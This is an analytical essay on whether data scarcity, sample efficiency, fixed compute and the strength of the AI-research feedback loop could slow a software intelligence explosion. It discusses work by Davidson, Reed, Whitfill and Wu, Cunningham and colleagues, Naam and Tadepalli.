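*The data black hole at the center of AI* describes the AI companies' plan as automating AI research first and then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. This plan works only if AI systems can do that research while they still learn inefficiently. The essay leaves open whether they can, but its evidence suggests this may be difficult, because if a model needs hundreds of experts to teach it each skill, it may also need them for each skill used in AI research.

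Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that models can't practise some tasks in bulk. Building a company, for example, may take months or years to show results. The same problem applies to some AI research. Making a small program run faster is easy to practise, but choosing a line of research that will prove useful in two years is much more like building a company.

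AI companies are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks will teach models general skills, including how to learn from experience within a session. Patel considers it an open question whether this will work. If it does, a model might not need separate training for every part of a researcher's job.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in July 2026, presents a stronger version of the objection. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, argues that much of the data needed to automate AI research doesn't exist. Researchers rarely write down how they choose experiments, coordinate dozens of projects or keep a huge computing cluster running, and better sample efficiency can't help a model learn from records that nobody has made.

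Companies could start making such records, but Reed expects this to take a long time. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, he thinks developers would need months of recordings before they could begin training on them. The first attempt would fail, and they would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He suspects that delays like these would stretch an intelligence explosion over several more years.

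The TSMC example isn't relevant to a software intelligence explosion, which by definition needs no new chips. The skills it needs belong to people who already work at AI companies, and those companies can record their own staff more easily than a factory in another country. Reed's argument about judgement is more convincing, because a recording shows which experiment a researcher chose but not always why.

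Expert time is also scarce. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice tasks for AI companies, including tasks that teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions. He told Transformer that there are a limited number of top specialists in such attacks to hire, and that working too fast would "just produce slop". Davidson is more optimistic about the data shortage in general, saying that "the market economy will find a way". AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and by some guesses they use around 20% of their computation to generate data.

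### Davidson's analysis

Davidson answers the data objection at length in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He accepts that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, but his main claim is about what happens once that research is automated.

He starts from the point at which a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. He guesses that the two together might then supply ten times as much thinking as the people alone. Since he attributes about half of research progress to thinking and half to computation, this would make software progress about three times as fast (the square root of 10).

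Davidson doesn't expect the amount of data to be a problem from then on. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate improvements that reduce both the computation and the data needed for the same performance. Researchers also don't need new data for every experiment, because they can test many methods on the same text. Davidson does expect two other problems to slow progress.

He calls one of them the "paradigm tax". He expects the first AI systems that match human researchers to do so by being faster, more numerous and better read, while still needing more examples to learn anything new. They will have millions of articles, tutorials and programs from which to learn about the transformer, but only a few papers, all written by AI, about a technique that an AI system invented last month. Models could therefore match people on techniques they learned from human writing, then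 fall behind as research moves on to new ones.

Companies could have AI systems write a large amount of varied text and code that uses a new technique, though models often learn less from such text than from human writing. They could also make models better at learning from a prompt, or avoid techniques that are hard to teach. The first two options take work, and the third means giving up some promising ideas, so all three slow progress.

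The paradigm tax seems to be real, at least for current models. Even when Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 the paper on a recent training method, the model couldn't match the method's results. But people also have to learn new techniques, and they too start with little experience of them. Davidson expects AI eventually to learn new techniques much better than people do, because thousands of copies of a model can practise a technique at the same time.

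Data also gets harder to improve once it is better than what human experts can produce. Until now, developers have improved data largely by removing bad text or paying for expert work. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as examples. A system that is better than the bankers can't learn much from copying them. It has to produce better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time, which takes computation.

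Davidson thinks this is possible, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Experts already write problems they couldn't solve but whose answers they can check. In many areas, data has been getting close to the best people can produce. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

He argues that both problems lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Suppose it would take 4 months to get from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI, and 1 more month to get from there to superintelligence. If the need for data makes everything take 50% longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months. The second step still takes a quarter as long as the first. He would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

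### If the delay doesn't stay the same

Davidson's conclusion follows if the proportional delay is constant, but the delay could grow. The first techniques AI systems invent will probably resemble those people have written about, and later ones may resemble them less and less. Each improvement in data may also require more thinking per example than the previous improvement did.

The stronger the acceleration, the faster the delay factor would have to grow to stop it. In his example, each step takes a quarter as long as the one before, so the delay factor would have to quadruple with each step. But if r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 89% as long as the last, and the delay factor would only have to grow by just over 12% per doubling. The argument is therefore robust only if r is well above 1.

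Some delays may also have a fixed length. Suppose three steps would take 4 months, 1 month and about a week without delays, but each also requires two months of collecting results from outside the company. They would then take 6 months, 3 months, and about 2 months and a week. Progress would speed up at first but could never go faster than one step every two months. Davidson's proportional delay makes sense for work that AI systems can do themselves, since they do it faster as they improve, but less sense for anything that has to wait for people or for events in the world.

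The delay could also shrink if AI systems find better ways to learn from a few papers. Each new technique would then be easier to master than the last, and progress would accelerate more than Davidson's example suggests.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter made a more basic objection. Researchers need good judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, and in a fast-moving field they have to keep updating that judgement from a small number of results. If this takes human-level sample efficiency, AI systems can't sustain an intelligence explosion until human researchers, with AI as an assistant, have solved the sample efficiency problem.

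Davidson answers a similar objection in a footnote. When AI systems match people, he expects people to keep doing the parts of research that have little data. If the AI systems had to work alone, they could partly make up for weak judgement by checking everything and thinking for a very long time. This would slow them down considerably, but their other advantages could outweigh the delay.

The evidence doesn't settle who is right. Checking didn't get the agents that tried to write conference papers to fundamentally change course, even after dozens of critical reviews. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic compared how well people and models make research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 beat people 50% of the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time. That suggests judgement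 can improve without human-level sample efficiency, but choosing well in a current project is easier than keeping up with a field that AI systems are changing every month.

### Research with a fixed stock of chips

Software progress could also slow if training runs stopped growing, because some improvements help more in larger runs. Davidson concedes that this could "very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Davidson supposes that progress might be half as fast with training compute held constant, which would halve r.

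If r is 1.2, halving it gives 0.6. The second doubling of efficiency then takes 9.5 months instead of 5.3, and the first ten doublings take 86 years instead of about three. An explosion would still happen after the halving only if r had started above 2. Davidson calls this a shortage of computation rather than of data, which is reasonable, since more text wouldn't help a company that lacked the computation to train on it.

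Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training compute limits how much better algorithms can help, so a company that has reached the limit needs more chips before a new algorithm is useful. But they point out that researchers may have found methods for large training runs because companies were paying for large runs. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers would have reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size, as university researchers with little computing power already do.

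Chips also limit the number of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. A million AI researchers could make rapid progress on a fixed supply of chips if they can get the same answers from smaller or better-designed tests. Otherwise, progress will hit a ceiling however much they think.

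The elasticity of substitution measures how much companies switch from one input to another when relative prices change. If salaries doubled relative to the price of computation, companies with an elasticity of 2.58 would use about six times as much computation per employee (2 to the power of 2.58), while those with an elasticity of 0 wouldn't change the ratio at all. An elasticity above 1 means that thinking can replace enough computation for an intelligence explosion to be possible.

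Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations of staff, wages and computation at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured research computation in FLOP, the elasticity was 2.58. They then measured it by how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run, because such experiments need more computation as models grow. The elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same data therefore suggest either that an explosion is possible or that a shortage of chips would prevent it, depending on what counts as an experiment.

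The second estimate depends heavily on a guess. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by its training compute, so their assumption makes this number constant. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs.

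Greater sample efficiency would also ease the shortage of computation, because AI researchers who learned more from each experiment would need fewer experiments.

### How strong the loop is now

The number r describes a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the feedback is while people still do much of the work. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if

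r × gain in research from better models × gain in capability from better software > 1

They assume that software efficiency and research input both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On past trends, a model gains about 6.5 points each time efficiency rises 2.7-fold. If r is 1, a 6.5-point gain has to raise research productivity 2.7-fold too, or about 15% per point.

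Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the productivity of Anthropic's staff rose by about 9% for each of the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They base this on a survey in which staff said Claude made them about four times as productive, and they assume the gain was close to zero when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. By this estimate, the feedback would need to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself.

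Both the 9% figure and the threshold are rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and research output rises less than staff productivity because it also depends on computation. But the 9% is an average since early 2025, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, while research input triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough.

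Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is much more sceptical. In a guest essay for the blog Noahpinion, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His estimate may differ from that of Cunningham and colleagues largely because of different assumptions about how much AI helps researchers today. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported being only 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI. If that gain had come over the same 16 points, productivity would have risen 2% to 4% per point, and the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

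Naam also uses OpenAI's records of its models' performance on real research tasks. The models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that success falls to 80% for tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate on METR software tasks of about three hours. The tasks are different, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much benchmarks overstate ability, but a system that often needs help with tasks of under an hour can't yet run a research programme alone.

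In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led, so even the trend deserves some caution. People still supervised the work Claude led. According to Naam, Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the tasks but completed none autonomously. Anthropic also reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

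Automating a large share of research work may not make research much faster, because the remaining tasks can hold everything up. But the lack of visible acceleration is only weak evidence that the self-improvement loop is harmless. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI progress, like the one for an epidemic. When it exceeds 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one generation of models to the next. This growth can begin before anyone notices faster progress. Progress can also be fast for other reasons while the number is below 1.

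Agents seem to run out of ideas sooner than people do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up NanoGPT, a program that trains a small language model. People can make the program 1% faster for about $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made hardly any further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. NanoGPT is only one program, and people had already spent a lot of effort speeding it up.

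Progress could also come in spurts. If two steps of training each take half the computation, and AI systems can improve only one of them, they can at most double overall efficiency. In a separate note, METR reports that two of the paper's authors don't find the evidence for any single obstacle overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In the newest estimate, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) treats the ability to do more kinds of research and the ability to do more work per chip as separate requirements. Tadepalli objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, because they imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI systems to take over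 the remaining human tasks quickly and to keep doing more work per chip. Efficiency gains alone would leave progress limited by the tasks humans still do, while AI systems that learned new tasks without becoming more efficient would have to spread a fixed stock of chips over more and more work.

Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each requirement, and both have to exceed 1.

| | Central estimate | 95% range |
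|---|---|---|
| Taking over more research tasks | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Doing more work per unit of computation | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Tadepalli ran many simulations, drawing each input from its range of uncertainty, and 49% produced an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth with the slowest growth in efficiency exploded, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing how fast efficiency improves would resolve more of the uncertainty than knowing everything else in the model.

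The 49% figure is probably too high as a forecast, at least for an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. The model leaves out the computation needed for experiments and training and has no term for data. Because the central estimate is only 1.07, even a small drag that grew as AI improved could stop the acceleration.

In reality, the stock of chips will keep growing. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. No real economy can grow infinitely, but the result shows that a weak software loop could lead to rapid acceleration if AI generates enough income. Cunningham and colleagues note that higher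 output also pays for data, so this loop could ease the data shortage too, though more slowly than software can improve.

### Jobs outside AI research

An AI system that is superhuman at AI research still won't know how to run a particular factory or hospital ward. Davidson expects it to learn such jobs quickly because it will have designed a much better way of learning. He argues that learning methods carry over between fields much better than the knowledge a network gains from training. AlphaZero's training method worked for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer was designed for text and now also handles images and sound.

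He proposes that AI researchers develop a learning method on some computer tasks, test it on very different ones and keep improving it until it works on both. This seems a sensible way to find a general method, but computer tasks differ from physical ones because software doesn't break or get tired, and it usually reports an error at once. Transformer describes sceptics who doubt that a method developed entirely on computers would work as well in the physical world.

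Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. That would be plenty for a learner as efficient as a person, but very little for current methods. At 2,000 working hours a year, it is about 600,000 hours. By comparison, Tesla's customers have supervised its driving software for about 500 times as long. The recordings would therefore be enough only if AI researchers had already closed most of the gap in sample efficiency.

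He thinks they probably will, but is unsure whether models that start from random parameters will ever learn from as little data as people do. He is more hopeful about models that learn within a long session, especially if they can store what they learn as internal numbers rather than words. Companies could also generate practice material from a small amount of real data.

Employers may not want to share their data, since it often gives them an advantage over competitors. Davidson suggests that an AI company could pay them more than the data earns them now, or train a model that only they can use. But each firm may prefer to hold out. In his example, three firms earn $1 each. If all three sell their data, their industry earns $9, or $3 each, but if only two sell, it earns $5 and the third firm can demand $4 of that. A legal ban or employee resistance could also delay a deal. He still guesses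 that in competitive industries AI would learn most work within a year of the explosion, because firms that refused would lose business to those that didn't.

A year may be realistic for accounting or programming, because four months of recordings would include many complete tasks and their results. It is much less plausible for the jobs Patel had in mind. A thousand company founders could wear cameras for four months, but it would take years to find out which had made good decisions.
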